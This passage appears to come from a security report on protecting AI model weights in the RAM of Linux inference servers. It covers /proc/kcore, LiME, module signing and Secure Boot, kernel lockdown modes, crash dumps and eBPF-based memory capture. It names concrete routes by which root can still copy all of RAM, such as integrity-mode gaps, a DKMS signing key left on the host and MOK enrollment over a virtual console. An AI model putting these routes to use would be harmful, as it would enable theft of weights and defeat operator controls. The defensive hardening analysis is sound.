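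An alert when a program opens /proc/kcore should produce few false alarms, because few programs on a production model server have a reason to open it. This is more useful than an alert on AVML itself, which would miss any other program that reads the same file. The record has to go to another machine at once, since root may be able to stop the logging or alter local logs. Watching for large new files on disk is not enough, because LinuxLinks' software directory entry *AVML* lists streaming to remote storage without a local copy among the tool's features.

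### Restricting and removing /proc/kcore

Only root, the file's owner, has permission to read /proc/kcore. A program that opens it must also have CAP_SYS_RAWIO and pass the lockdown check. Root inside a container with its own user namespace (a separate set of user identities) fails the capability check even if it seems to have full privileges in the container. AVML needs additional privileges, usually including CAP_SYS_ADMIN, partly because the kernel's list of RAM ranges hides the real addresses from less privileged programs.

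Operators can remove these capabilities from services that run as root but do not need them, so that an intruder who takes over such a service cannot simply open /proc/kcore. This does little against an administrator who can start a new program with full privileges. The kernel also checks capabilities only when a program opens the file, so a program that drops them afterward can keep reading.

The build option PROC_KCORE decides whether `/proc/kcore` exists. It is off by default, but mainstream distributions have enabled it. The kernel's hardening profile turns it off, as does the Kernel Self Protection Project's *Recommended Settings*, a list from a group that works to make Linux harder to attack. The reason given in both is that the file "exposes kernel text image layout", meaning the location of the kernel's code in memory, which can help an attacker exploit a flaw. On a host that holds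 decrypted weights, a better reason to turn it off is that the file also exposes the contents of RAM.

Administrators cannot change PROC_KCORE after the kernel is built. ATO Pathways' *Disable support for /proc/kkcore*, a rule for automated security checks, lists recompiling as the only remedy and rates the problem as low severity. That rating is misleading for a model server that requires signed modules and has closed /dev/mem, because /proc/kcore can be the easiest remaining way to copy all of RAM. The rating may suit a general-purpose server, where root has many other powers.

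An operator that recompiles the kernel to remove /proc/kcore has to build, sign and update that kernel itself, and may lose the distribution's support. A large AI company can manage this and may do so already. For others, the kernel lockdown feature's confidentiality mode blocks access to the file without removing it.

The kernel's hardening profile also makes the kernel zero memory when a program or the kernel frees it, so freed load buffers no longer leave copies of the weights for an image to capture. The setting does not protect weights still in use.

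### What stops working without the file

Removing /proc/kcore mainly affects people who debug kernels. drgn, a scriptable debugger, needs the file to work on a live kernel, according to drgn's *Support Matrix*. Oracle's *Getting Started With corelens* describes a troubleshooting tool that reads the same file on running Oracle Linux systems. gdb can no longer inspect the live kernel, and the crash utility needs /dev/crash if STRICT_DEVMEM also blocks access to /dev/mem. AVML usually stops working too, so the company's own responders need another method, such as a hypervisor snapshot.

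makedumpfile, which writes compact crash dumps, can read /proc/kcore to estimate how much disk space a dump would need, as Red Hat's *makedumpfile fails with --mem-usage and --show-stats options on /proc/kcore* shows. Without the file, administrators have to estimate the space another way.

Serving a model requires none of these tools. An operator could keep /proc/kcore on test machines without valuable weights and leave it out of production kernels, but some production faults could then not be debugged where they occur. The standard kernel has no equally simple substitute now that /dev/kmem is gone.

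Removing /proc/kcore does not disable crash dumps, which depend on a different build option, PROC_VMCORE. After a crash, a second kernel starts and presents the first kernel's memory as /proc/vmcore, also in ELF format. A saved dump can contain plaintext weights, depending on which pages the operator's settings exclude, so crash dump storage needs as much protection as storage for forensic images.

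## LiME, loadable kernel modules and signature checks

Restricting `/dev/mem` and removing `/proc/kcore` leaves root with no ready-made file to copy RAM from. But on a machine with default settings, root can still load new code into the kernel, and that code can read RAM directly.

Linux allows this mainly for drivers. A distribution's kernel has to support far more hardware than any one machine contains, so the distribution compiles most drivers as loadable kernel modules, separate files that the kernel can add to itself while it runs. According to Linux man-pages' *init_module(2)*, when a program loads a module, the kernel copies it into kernel memory, fills in the addresses of the kernel functions it uses, sets any parameters the program supplied, and runs the module's start-up function. The program needs CAP_SYS_MODULE, a different capability from the CAP_SYS_RAWIO that `/dev/mem` and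 `/proc/kcore` require, so operators who strip capabilities from a service have to remove both.

After that, the module is part of the kernel and can read the direct map like other kernel code. The kernel runs the checks on `/dev/mem` and `/proc/kcore` only when a program uses those files, so they do not affect a module.

The kernel therefore has to stop an unwanted module before it loads. *Kernel Self-Protection*, in the Linux kernel documentation, suggests building a kernel without modules, turning off module loading on a running machine, or accepting only modules from a trusted source, usually by checking signatures.

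### LiME's origin in phone forensics

LiME (Linux Memory Extractor) is the standard module for copying RAM. Joe Sylve, a researcher at a forensics company in New Orleans, developed it after studying in 2011 whether people could safely read classified information on Android phones. The US Department of Defense did not let its employees read sensitive data on mobile devices because someone might recover the data from a lost phone, and Sylve wanted to know what could be recovered from a phone's RAM. Sylve told Linux.com in *Physical Memory Analysis with the LiME Linux Memory Extractor* that attempts to adapt the usual tool, fmem, to Android had failed, so he wrote a new one, which he first called DMD.

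LiME acquires memory in three steps, according to workshop slides by Sylve (2012). It reads the kernel's list of physical address ranges and selects those marked System RAM. For each page in those ranges, it translates the physical address into a virtual address the kernel can use. It then reads the page and writes it to a file or sends it over a network connection. On a 64-bit server, the translation consists of adding the base address of the direct map to the physical address.

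LiME copies memory in kernel mode and needs no companion program on the machine. Whoever loads the module sets the destination and file format as parameters. AVML instead reads each page into an ordinary program, which passes it back to the kernel for writing. According to the project's README, *LiME* (jtsylve), copying in the kernel is more forensically sound, since a tool that uses less memory overwrites less evidence. LiME can also compress the copy and compute its hash, so an investigator can later show that nobody has altered the file.

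By default, LiME gives up on a whole memory region if any page in it takes more than a second to read. On a phone this might lose a couple of hundred megabytes, but a large server may list most of its RAM as a few very large ranges, so one slow page could leave a responder without most of the image. The person running LiME can turn off this time limit.

### A header for each range

LiME can write three file formats, which differ in how they treat the gaps between ranges of RAM. In an example from Sylve's slides, a phone has one range of 232 MiB starting at physical address `20000000` and another of 192 MiB starting at `30000000`.

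The raw format joins the two ranges and discards their physical addresses. The file is 424 MiB, but most forensic tools cannot analyse it because they need those addresses to follow page tables. The padded format starts at address 0 and fills the gaps with zeros, so each byte's offset in the file equals its physical address. This file is 960 MiB, more than half of it zeros.

The third format, which shares the tool's name, puts a 32-byte header in front of each range. For the phone, this adds 64 bytes to the 424 MiB. Volatility Foundation's *Lime Address Space* and docs.rs' *lime_rs*, a software library for reading these files, give the fields:

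| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Magic number | 4 bytes | `4C694D45`, the letters "LiME" in ASCII |
| Version | 4 bytes | 1 |
| Start address | 8 bytes | Physical address of the range's first byte |
| End address | 8 bytes | Physical address of the range's last byte |
| Reserved | 8 bytes | Zeros |

The data follows immediately, and the next header comes after the last byte of the range. To find a physical address in the file, an analyst reads the headers until one covers that address, and then calculates:

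position in file = header's position + 32 + (physical address − start address)

If the server in the earlier example has a range starting at `100000000`, the weight at `140000010` is one gibibyte plus 48 bytes past the start of that range's header.

The format has outlasted the circumstances that produced it. Oliveri and colleagues call it the de facto standard for Linux memory images, and their own tool, LEMON, writes it as AVML does. The module is still in use too: Trail of Bits' *mquire* (2026), which introduces a new analysis program, recommends LiME for making the image. The fixed magic number also helps defenders, who can search their storage for old memory images that someone forgot to delete. (The bytes appear in reverse order in the file. Such a search misses compressed images.)

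### A separate build for each kernel

A compiled module contains assumptions about the kernel, such as the offset of a particular field in a data structure. These details change between kernel versions and even between builds of the same version with different options. A module built with the wrong assumptions may read the wrong memory or crash the machine.

The kernel guards against this with a text string in each module, recording the kernel version and main features it was compiled for. Some kernels use a finer check, in which the module carries a hash for every kernel function it uses, calculated from the types of the function's arguments and result. The kernel compares these hashes instead of the version number. In practice, investigators compile LiME against the header files of the exact kernel on the target machine.

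Building a LiME module for each kernel release takes a lot of work. CERT's *Changes for lime-kernel-objects* (2014) lists a May update that added ready-made modules for 15 more Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux kernel releases, about six weeks after the previous update. Sylve hoped that volunteers would build a shared library of modules for the most common devices.

He also thought the requirement protected people's privacy, because anyone misusing LiME would need physical access to the device and a module compiled for its kernel. That was reasonable for phones in 2012, but it gives a model server very little protection. A remote user with root access can load a module, and the major distributions publish their kernel headers. *The Configurability of the Linux Kernel and the Implications on Security* (Franzen, 2024) describes a memory-capturing module that does not need the target kernel's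 build environment. The version checks prevent accidents but are not a reliable defense against attackers.

### How the kernel checks a signature

Module signing is a security check that uses a pair of keys: a private key that creates signatures and a public key that can only verify them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility*, the build process normally generates a new pair, signs the modules with the private key, and puts the public key into the kernel. The signature goes at the end of the module file, followed by a fixed line of text marking its presence. It covers every byte before it, including debugging information, so trimming the file afterwards invalidates the signature.

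When a program asks the kernel to load a module, the kernel proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the program has CAP_SYS_MODULE and that nobody has turned off module loading.
2. It looks for a signature at the end of the file. If it finds one that it cannot parse, it refuses the module.
3. It searches its trusted public keys for the one that matches the signature. If it has the key but the signature does not fit the file, it refuses the module.
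4. If the module has no signature, or a signature from an unknown key, the outcome depends on the build option MODULE_SIG_FORCE.
5. If the module passes, the kernel checks the version information, links the module and runs it.

All of this happens in kernel mode, so root cannot defeat the check by replacing the program that loads modules.

| Module | MODULE_SIG_FORCE off | MODULE_SIG_FORCE on |
|---|---|---|
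| Valid signature from a trusted key | Loads | Loads |
| No signature, or an unknown key | Loads and taints the kernel | Refused |
| Trusted key, but the file has changed | Refused | Refused |
| Unreadable signature | Refused | Refused |

(The manual page for loading modules suggests that an invalid signature also merely taints the kernel when the option is off. The kernel's own documentation is explicit that a mismatch always leads to refusal.)

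Tainting sets a flag that lasts until the next reboot. Kernel developers use it to recognise crash reports from machines running code they did not write. Tainting does not restrict the module, so a kernel with the option off will load LiME for anyone who has root. The flag has some value as evidence, because an unsigned module adds the letter E to the kernel's taint flags, which an operator can collect from every model server. A GPU server may already show other letters, because drivers from outside the standard kernel also set flags. An unexpected E should be investigated, but a missing E proves little, since a module in kernel mode can clear the flag.

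Distributions commonly leave MODULE_SIG_FORCE off and require signatures only when the machine boots with Secure Boot. Kernel lockdown, described in the Linux man page *kernel_lockdown(7)* and covered in the next section, enforces this requirement. Administrators can also require signatures with a boot parameter. Two servers with the same kernel package may therefore treat an unsigned module differently, so the operator has to check how each one booted.

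### Which keys the kernel trusts

Root can list the kernel's built-in keys but can add a new one only if a key already in the list has signed it. The company that builds the kernel can include other keys at build time, and on some systems the kernel also loads keys from the firmware.

How the private key is handled matters as much. Messmer (2026), in *What is Secure Boot?*, describes kernels whose builders generate a key for one build, sign that build's modules and then discard the key, so nobody can later steal it or use it to sign anything else. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, instead signs its modules with a long-lived key, according to Ubuntu's *UEFI Secure Boot*. This is easier to manage, but anyone who stole the key could sign modules for many machines.

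The list of trusted signers can also be longer than an administrator expects. The Debian Wiki shows boot messages from a Lenovo laptop whose kernel found two Lenovo certificates and two Microsoft certificates in the firmware, alongside Debian's own. Ubuntu's kernels accept modules signed with any key in the firmware's database. A company that runs a fixed set of servers has little reason to trust so many outsiders, and could replace the factory keys with its own if the firmware allows it. It would then have to sign the boot software itself, along with any firmware components that depend on the old keys.

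### Turning off module loading

In 2009, Cook's kernel change *modules* added a simpler control than signature checks, a setting called modules_disabled. Once an administrator turns it on, the kernel neither loads nor unloads any module, signed or unsigned, and even root cannot turn the setting off without rebooting. Cook's blog post *blocking module loading* (kees, 2009) announced it for Linux 2.6.31. Anvin had considered a similar one-way compromise for `/dev/mem` a few months earlier.

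According to Ubuntu's *Kernel protections*, administrators could once remove the module-loading capability from the whole system, until a change in Linux 2.6.25 made this impossible. Ubuntu recommends combining the newer setting with a block on kexec, which starts a different kernel directly from the running one. Otherwise root could replace the restricted kernel with one without that setting.

Disabling module loading after start-up suits model servers well because their hardware rarely changes. An operator can load the GPU, network and storage drivers first and then turn the setting on. It blocks even signed modules that root should not load. However, nobody can add a driver later without a reboot, and the company's own responders cannot load LiME either.

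A reboot also clears the setting, so a startup instruction has to turn it on again each time the machine starts. An intruder with root can re-enable module loading by removing that instruction and restarting the server. Operators should investigate any reboot they did not plan.

### From the firmware to the module

Signature checks have a similar weakness, because root could install a kernel that accepts every module and reboot into it. Secure Boot prevents this by starting the checks in the firmware, before anything on the disk has run.

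On a typical x86 server with Ubuntu, the chain has four links:

1. The firmware checks shim, a small program that starts first. Microsoft signs shim, and most x86 machines come with Microsoft's certificates in their firmware.
2. Shim contains Canonical's public key and uses it to check GRUB, the boot loader.
3. GRUB finds the kernel on the disk and has its signature checked before starting it.
4. The kernel checks each module.

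If a check fails before the kernel starts, the boot stops. Each stage also checks a list of revoked keys and files, which lets vendors withdraw trust from a boot loader with a known flaw. Messmer explains that the holder of the Key Exchange Key, typically an operating system vendor such as Microsoft, must sign updates to the lists of trusted and revoked signatures, and that the machine's manufacturer, who holds the top-level Platform Key, must approve any change to the Key Exchange Key.

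Signature checks need to cover every stage, from the boot loader to the kernel and its modules. When Ubuntu introduced Secure Boot in version 12.04, it enforced signatures on the boot loader but not on the kernel, so root could still have started a modified kernel. Ubuntu has also checked the kernel and its modules since version 18.04.

On Ubuntu, the chain does not cover the initrd, a temporary file system that the kernel uses while starting. An intruder who alters it can run programs as root before the normal system is up and could, for example, keep modules_disabled from taking effect. These programs run in user mode, so the kernel still checks the modules they try to load.

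### Why a new key needs a reboot

Owners sometimes need to run modules that their distribution did not sign. Shim lets them add their own keys, called Machine Owner Keys (MOKs). If root could add a key entirely from the running system, signature checks would not stop root from loading its own modules. Shim therefore requires confirmation outside the running system. Root submits the public key and chooses a one-time password. At the next boot, before Linux starts, shim opens a key management screen where someone must review the key, confirm it and enter the password. The machine then reboots again. The Debian Wiki explains that this prevents malicious software on the running system from enrolling a key by itself.

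Oliveri and colleagues point out that the reboot normally destroys the contents of RAM, and with them the evidence. If LiME does not already have a trusted signature on the server, an investigator cannot use it to find out what was in memory during the attack.

A thief, by contrast, could enroll a key and wait for the model server to load the weights again after the reboot, but would first have to get the enrollment confirmed at the console.

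That confirmation does not always require a person in the data centre. Intel's *UEFI Secure Boot* notes that users cannot reach the screen through SSH but can through a virtual console. Most servers have a management controller that provides one over the network, and cloud companies often offer something similar through the customer's account. An intruder with root and console access can complete both halves of the enrolment. Operators should therefore give the two kinds of access to different people and regularly compare the keys on each server with the list they expect.

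### GPU drivers and the key on the host

The weakest point on a GPU server may be a signing key that its own software created. NVIDIA's driver is not part of the standard kernel, so administrators often install it through DKMS (Dynamic Kernel Module System), which compiles the driver on the machine and recompiles it after each kernel update. Debian's wiki explains that Debian cannot sign a module it did not build, so DKMS signs the module with a Machine Owner Key that it generates on the machine. The private key stays on the disk so that DKMS can sign the module again after the next update.

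Ubuntu does the same for third-party drivers and acknowledges that storing the key where root can read it "effectively eliminates the security boundary between root and kernel mode". Root can use the key to sign any module, including one that copies memory, and the module will pass every check even when Secure Boot is on and the kernel requires signatures.

Ubuntu limits the damage in two ways, but neither helps here. It creates the key only on machines that need a third-party driver, but a GPU server needs one. It also marks the key as valid only for modules, so recent versions of shim will not accept a boot loader or kernel signed with it, but a thief who can load a module does not need a different kernel.

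Ubuntu considers the arrangement an acceptable compromise because someone with root and console access already has a great deal of control. That is fair for a desktop computer with one owner, but a company that wants to keep its administrators from copying the weights, as RAND's SL3 intends, depends on the boundary that the stored key removes. Neither Debian nor Ubuntu singles out GPU drivers in this advice, and it is unknown how many AI companies leave a signing key on their model servers. Large operators may well build their drivers elsewhere, but for everyone else the convenient default is to keep the key on the server, which is insecure.

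The remedy is to compile and sign the driver on a separate build machine and send only the finished module to the servers. Ubuntu also offers prebuilt NVIDIA modules, signed by Canonical, for some of its kernels. The kernel's documentation advises owners to destroy a private key after use or move it somewhere secure, and its build tools can use a key held in a hardware device that signs data without revealing the key. On servers that previously used DKMS, an intruder may already have copied the private key, so the operator should delete it from the disk and also remove the public key from the list of trusted keys, which again takes a reboot and someone at the console.

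Moving the signing key off the host to a build machine achieves little if an administrator of the model servers can submit a module and get it signed without anyone else reviewing it. The people who approve signatures should not have root on those servers.

### Signed modules that read memory

Even when the private key is well guarded, a valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed that exact file. It does not show what the code does, or that the code has no flaws an intruder could use to enter the kernel. For example, a vendor-signed copy of the /dev/crash driver will pass the kernel's signature check. Operators should remove such modules from their servers or turn on modules_disabled before anyone can load them.

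Oliveri and colleagues regard tools signed and installed in advance as impractical for incident responders who first see a machine after an attack. A company that runs its own servers, however, can compile LiME for each of its kernels and sign the modules before an incident. The risk is that anyone who loads one of these modules on a server that runs a matching kernel and trusts the signing key can copy all of that server's RAM.

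The LiME module should never be stored on the model servers. The company can keep it offline and require a second person's approval to release it. The company can also sign LiME with a separate key, so that revoking the key after a leak does not also disable the GPU driver. Version checks give a little protection against a leaked copy, since an old copy will often fail to load after a kernel update.

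## Kernel lockdown and its two modes

Secure Boot verifies the kernel before it starts, and signature checks verify the modules it loads afterwards. Root can still undo both if another interface lets it change the running kernel. Kernel lockdown closes many such interfaces. Its integrity mode is meant to stop root from changing the running kernel. Its confidentiality mode is also meant to stop root from reading the kernel's memory, including the direct map and therefore nearly all of RAM. Stealing weights requires only reading memory, which integrity mode is not meant to prevent, and the mainstream distributions turn on only integrity mode.

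### Why Secure Boot needed it

In the slides *Why lock down the kernel?*, Matthew Garrett, who wrote the first version, defines a boot loader as code that can read a file, place it in physical memory and jump to it in kernel mode. The Linux kernel fits that definition because its kexec feature can start a second kernel without going back through the firmware. If the firmware checks the boot loader's signature and the boot loader checks the kernel's, but the kernel then starts any kernel root supplies, those signatures no longer guarantee anything about the system that ends up running.

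Root didn't need a second kernel either. In a 2020 post, Garrett (mjg59) pointed out that root could alter the kernel in memory and leave a program on disk to repeat the change at every start. The signed kernel on disk would still pass its signature check.

### The argument over Secure Boot

The idea is older than Secure Boot. NetBSD added a similar restriction, securelevel, in 1994. According to Garrett's slides, Alan Cox suggested it for Linux in 1998 and Torvalds rejected it. Ten years later, Cox dismissed the restriction on `/dev/mem` because root had so many other ways into the kernel, which lockdown also tries to close.

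Garrett posted the first patches in 2012. They put the restricted features behind a new capability, but security-conscious programs drop every capability they do not expect to need. Such a program would either drop the new capability and stop working, or keep it and leave the security hole open. A later version won tentative agreement in 2014, but Garrett then changed jobs. David Howells of Red Hat took over the patches and audited every module parameter in the kernel for ways around them. Meanwhile, most mainstream distributions shipped their own variants.

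By April 2018 the dispute had narrowed to one patch, which turned lockdown on automatically whenever a machine started with Secure Boot. Torvalds objected that the two features had nothing to do with each other. He argued that a program might work on his machine but fail under lockdown on a user's, with the same distribution and kernel configuration, because of a firmware setting neither of them had thought to mention. He also wrote that "either lockdown is good or not," and listed existing protections, including STRICT_DEVMEM, that worked the same however the machine had booted.

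Garrett replied that lockdown did break some programs, and that the distributions' documented remedy was to turn off Secure Boot validation. The distributions wanted an off switch that required verified action by the machine's owner, and Secure Boot already had one. Torvalds found this explanation "much more palatable" than the earlier arguments, though he still called the approach a hack and did not necessarily think it was the best option.

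The next day Garrett, writing as mjg59 (2018), argued in *Linux kernel lockdown and UEFI Secure Boot* that a boot parameter to disable lockdown would make it useless, since an attacker could pass the parameter too. He also argued that lockdown would protect less than it appears to on a machine that does not verify its kernel, because an attacker could replace the kernel on the disk and wait for a reboot.

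The version merged into Linux omitted the automatic link. In *Lockdown as a security module*, Corbet (2019) describes the 34th revision of the lockdown patches, which made lockdown a Linux security module, a component that the kernel calls before sensitive operations. SELinux is also a security module, but lockdown has to start much earlier because some boot parameters can be used against the kernel. Morris (2019) sent Torvalds the result that September as *Kernel lockdown patches for v5.4*, with 31 changes across 61 files. Torvalds reviewed them one by one, found "nothing objectionable" and merged them on 28 September.

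Garrett was right that lockdown is weak on a model server that will boot any kernel. Torvalds's separation of lockdown from Secure Boot is also useful, because it lets an operator choose either mode without depending on a distribution's policy.

The standard kernel still has no automatic link between Secure Boot and lockdown. When a Microsoft developer proposed one in 2025, Bouchinet (2025), a maintainer of lockdown, objected in *Secure Boot lock down* that nobody should have to turn off a firmware protection to disable a kernel feature. The distributions therefore keep adding the link themselves. Bouchinet noted that these additions had caused vulnerabilities such as CVE-2025-1272, which left lockdown off without warning on affected Fedora kernels. An operator should therefore read the mode from `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` on each running server instead of inferring it from Secure Boot.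 A change by Jeremy Cline, recorded in the kernel history hosted by BayLibre, lets monitoring programs read this file without root.

### What each mode blocks

The kernel numbers every restricted feature. It first lists the features that could let root change the kernel, then a marker for integrity mode, then the features that could only let root read it, and last a marker for confidentiality mode. Turning on a mode sets the kernel's lockdown level to that mode's marker. When a program tries to use a restricted feature, Howells's *lockdown.c* makes one comparison:

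refuse if lockdown level ≥ feature's number

In the Yocto Project's copy of the kernel source, `/dev/mem` is number 2, the integrity marker is 16 and `/proc/kcore` is 17. Integrity mode sets the lockdown level to 16, so the kernel blocks opening `/dev/mem` but allows `/proc/kcore`. Confidentiality mode raises the level above 17 and blocks both.

The table gives the main entries. The ones for the kernel's built-in debugger come from Google's copy of a later version.

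| Feature | What it could give root | Integrity mode | Confidentiality mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned modules | New code in the kernel | Blocked | Blocked |
| `/dev/mem` | Physical memory by address | Blocked | Blocked |
| kexec of unsigned images | A different kernel | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hibernation | RAM saved to disk, then restored over the running kernel | Blocked | Blocked |
| Direct PCI access | Device registers and device memory | Blocked | Blocked |
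| debugfs | Drivers' internal controls | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel debugger, writing | Changes to kernel memory | Blocked | Blocked |
| `/proc/kcore` | Nearly all of RAM | Allowed | Blocked |
| kprobes | Probes inside running kernel functions | Allowed | Blocked |
| eBPF reads | Kernel memory, including the direct map | Allowed | Blocked |
| Kernel debugger, reading | Kernel memory | Allowed | Blocked |
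| tracefs | Traces of what the kernel is doing | Allowed | Blocked |

Integrity mode closes some ways of reading memory because the same features also allow writing. It blocks all access to `/dev/mem`, including the device ranges that STRICT_DEVMEM leaves open. It also blocks direct PCI access, which matters on a GPU server. Each card has base address registers (BARs), which set where its registers and some or all of its memory appear in the physical address map. Without lockdown, root could map those ranges into an ordinary program and read graphics memory.

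Hibernation saves the contents of RAM, including the weights, to disk. According to the Linux manual page, lockdown forbids only unencrypted hibernation, but the kernel change disables all hibernation. A reader of Garrett's blog who had an encrypted swap partition complained about this. Few servers hibernate, so the loss is small.

eBPF lets root load small checked programs into the kernel. The 2019 patch that restricted it, which Garrett (2019) posted on Howells's behalf, was meant to keep private keys in kernel memory away from such programs. A reviewer objected that one of the functions it named as a way to read kernel memory in fact writes to the memory of ordinary programs. Android's copy of the list now has separate entries, with writes to user memory blocked in integrity mode and reads of kernel memory only in confidentiality mode.

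The list is reliable only if each dangerous driver checks whether the kernel is locked down. In May 2026, Ignatov (2026) of ALT Linux added a missing check to an old storage driver that could map any page of memory. The patch is part of *Lock down the kernel if booted in Secure Boot mode*, a series based on Fedora's and Debian's work. The standard list has no entry for the vendor driver `/dev/crash`, so whether lockdown closes that file depends on the vendor's code.

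When lockdown refuses an operation, the kernel also logs the program's name and the feature it tried to use. This gives administrators a record of `/dev/mem` attempts, which STRICT_DEVMEM no longer provides. Even one such message on a production model server deserves investigation, because the kernel limits how often it writes them and a burst of attempts may leave only a few.

### Does AVML work under lockdown?

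AVML can still read memory through `/proc/kcore` in integrity mode, although Microsoft warns in its README on Docs.rs that lockdown stops the tool. Howells wrote in the description of the kernel change that access to the file "is still permitted in integrity mode".

Microsoft's warning was probably true of many machines when lockdown was new. CentOS's *efi lockdown.patch*, an older distribution version, can only be on or off, so it could not block writes while allowing reads. An early Ubuntu patch for ARM machines selected "maximum confidentiality" under Secure Boot, and Debian used confidentiality mode by default before switching. The manual page can still lead readers to make the same mistake because it lists the restrictions without separating them by mode. The list includes `/proc/kcore` under the wrong name, `/dev/kcore`.

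Distributions have since moved to integrity mode. The code in Ignatov's series sets lockdown to that mode when it detects Secure Boot. On a current server with a standard distribution kernel and Secure Boot, root can therefore normally still copy nearly all of RAM through `/proc/kcore`. An administrator who relies on Microsoft's warning would wrongly believe that lockdown prevents this.

In *LEMON*, Oliveri and colleagues wrongly state that administrators can enable confidentiality mode only by recompiling the kernel. They can also enable it with a boot parameter, or as root while the machine is running. Until the next reboot, the lockdown level can be raised but not lowered. But a program that already has `/proc/kcore` open keeps its access after the mode changes, so confidentiality mode should be on from the start of the boot.

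### Crash dumps

Lockdown allows kexec for signed kernels, largely because crash dumps depend on it. In the usual setup, called kdump, the server reserves some RAM at boot and loads a second kernel into it. After a crash, this second kernel saves the old contents of memory.

Linux has two system calls for loading such a kernel. With the older one, a program assembles the new kernel in memory, so the running kernel has no signed file to check and lockdown disables the call. With the newer one, the running kernel reads the file and verifies its signature. According to the notes in Fedora's copy of Howells's *efi secureboot.patch*, Fedora leaves off the build option that would always require this signature, because lockdown enforces the requirement. A Fedora kernel may therefore accept an unsigned crash kernel when lockdown is off. In both lockdown modes, the kernel also accepts a file that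 IMA, Linux's system for checking files against stored signatures, has approved.

Neither mode limits what a signed crash kernel may save. The kernel's list of lockdown restrictions has no entry for crash dumps or `/proc/vmcore`. In confidentiality mode, root cannot read `/proc/kcore`, but after a crash the server can still write the same memory to disk. The dump does not normally include the GPUs' own memory.

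The signature covers the crash kernel but not its initrd, whose programs decide what to save and where. Root controls those programs on most servers, which is a strong reason to leave kdump off on production machines that hold weights. Operators can do this by not reserving memory for a crash kernel, but they will then have to reproduce crashes on test machines.

Operators that need production dumps can reduce the risk:

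- Load the crash kernel early in the boot, then turn on the kernel setting that refuses any further kexec loading until the next reboot. Root can no longer replace the crash kernel or its initrd in memory.
- Leave out the data of ordinary programs, cached files and free pages, which removes most copies of the weights. Kernel memory stays in the dump and can still contain disk encryption keys or buffers that the GPU driver allocated.
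- Encrypt the dump before it leaves the crash kernel, with a public key whose private half is kept off the server.
- Delete the stored dump once the fault is understood.

Kernel vendors often ask for a dump when a customer reports a crash. Operators should handle an unfiltered dump as carefully as a forensic image. They should also investigate every crash, since a root user can cause one deliberately.

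### Why distributions stop at integrity mode

In the 2020 post, Garrett advised general-purpose distributions to enable only integrity mode. Confidentiality mode protects secrets that even root should not see, such as a key the kernel uses to detect file changes made while the machine was off. Linux has no good way to mark which parts of kernel memory hold secrets, so the mode has to block access to all of it. This also disables tools that administrators use to trace and debug the kernel, and Garrett judged that the benefit did not justify losing them.

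Garrett considered two other solutions. Developers could tag the memory that holds secrets and block access only to that memory. Garrett thought this was the best long-term answer, but had found something similar hard to do for ordinary programs. A distribution could also use SELinux to restrict most programs and exempt approved, signed debugging tools. This was already possible, but took more work than a general-purpose distribution would want to do.

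The distributions came to the same conclusion. Debian switched to integrity mode, noting that Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE had recently done so. Its reason was that confidentiality mode restricts many useful features, including security monitoring through eBPF, and adds little in common use. Ubuntu's *Allow BPF tracing under lockdown* explains that lockdown in version 19.10 blocked kprobes and eBPF reads, which broke tracing tools. The proposed fix would let privileged users read some kernel data again, but Ubuntu reasoned that they could already do so on any machine without Secure Boot.

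Some of the complaints concern a harsher restriction than the current one. Ubuntu's *Disabling bpf() syscall on kernel lockdown break apps* lists Cilium (container networking), Suricata (intrusion detection) and Sysdig (monitoring) as programs that failed on Ubuntu kernels that disabled eBPF completely. The person who reported the problem expected networking programs to work mostly as before on Linux 5.4, which restricts only certain uses of eBPF. The report is therefore weak evidence that confidentiality mode would break a model server's network. Confidentiality mode is more likely to break tracing and monitoring tools, many of which need to read kernel memory.

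Distributions also need to keep lockdown on if they want their boot loaders to start on ordinary PCs. Ignatov notes that the people who review shim for signing ask how a distribution's kernel enforces lockdown under Secure Boot, and will not approve shim without an answer. Integrity mode meets this requirement with the least disruption.

### Confidentiality mode on an inference server

Garrett was advising distributions that have to suit everyone, and he allowed for exceptions: "People who need confidentiality mode probably already know that they do." A server that only runs a model is a good candidate for this mode. It holds weights that its own administrators should not be able to copy, and it runs a small, known set of programs that the operator can test in advance.

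The main drawback of confidentiality mode is that engineers and security tools can observe less of what the system is doing. Besides the tools that need `/proc/kcore`, engineers lose kprobes, which can help them find out why a driver is slow. Security agents that rely on eBPF may stop working or miss events, which could make intrusions harder to detect. The Linux audit system does not depend on the blocked features and can record part of what such an agent would, and the operator can monitor network traffic from outside the server. A company should test its agents in confidentiality mode before deciding whether to use it. If an essential agent fails, the company has to choose between detecting an intruder with root and denying that intruder a simple way to read all of RAM. For most model servers, denying access is the better choice, because an alert may arrive after the weights have been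 copied off the server.

AVML stops working too, but the company's responders can still load a signed copy of LiME. Root can do the same on a server that stores its own module signing key, so confidentiality mode gives little protection there.

The boot parameter also needs protection. Bouchinet notes that most distributions do not protect the kernel's boot parameters or its initrd, so root can change both and reboot. If root removed the lockdown parameter on a server with the usual distribution patch, the server would come back up in integrity mode, with the weights loaded again and `/proc/kcore` readable. Bouchinet recommends a unified kernel image, a single signed file that contains the kernel, its parameters and the initrd. Secure Boot then checks all three, including the initrd, which Ubuntu's boot chain leaves unchecked. An operator that compiles its own kernel can instead make confidentiality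 mode the default with a build option. The kernel configuration text hosted by the TOMOYO security project describes this option.

Lockdown does not stop root from attaching a debugger to the model server's process or opening a decrypted file. Yama, another Linux security module, can block all debugger access until the next reboot, but the file needs separate access controls.

An operator that cannot accept confidentiality mode could stay in integrity mode and build its kernel without `/proc/kcore`. That removes AVML's usual source but leaves eBPF. In integrity mode, an eBPF program loaded by root can read the direct map, and LEMON uses this to copy all of RAM. eBPF programs need no signature, and Melo (2020) listed signing them as future work in the conference abstract *eBPF in kernel lockdown mode*.

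## LEMON: reading memory through eBPF on a locked-down kernel

On a server in integrity mode, root can still load eBPF programs even if the operator has removed `/proc/kcore` and stores no module signing key on the machine. eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) is a small virtual machine inside the kernel, and much of the networking, tracing and security software on Linux depends on it. In March 2026, Oliveri and colleagues at the French research institute EURECOM presented LEMON, their eBPF-based forensic tool.

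### How an eBPF program gets into the kernel

A developer writes the program in a restricted form of C and compiles it to bytecode, which consists of instructions for the virtual machine. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026), a study of eBPF's security flaws, and *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describe the later stages:

1. An ordinary program passes the bytecode to the kernel in a system call.
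2. The verifier, a part of the kernel that analyses the bytecode without running it, accepts or rejects it.
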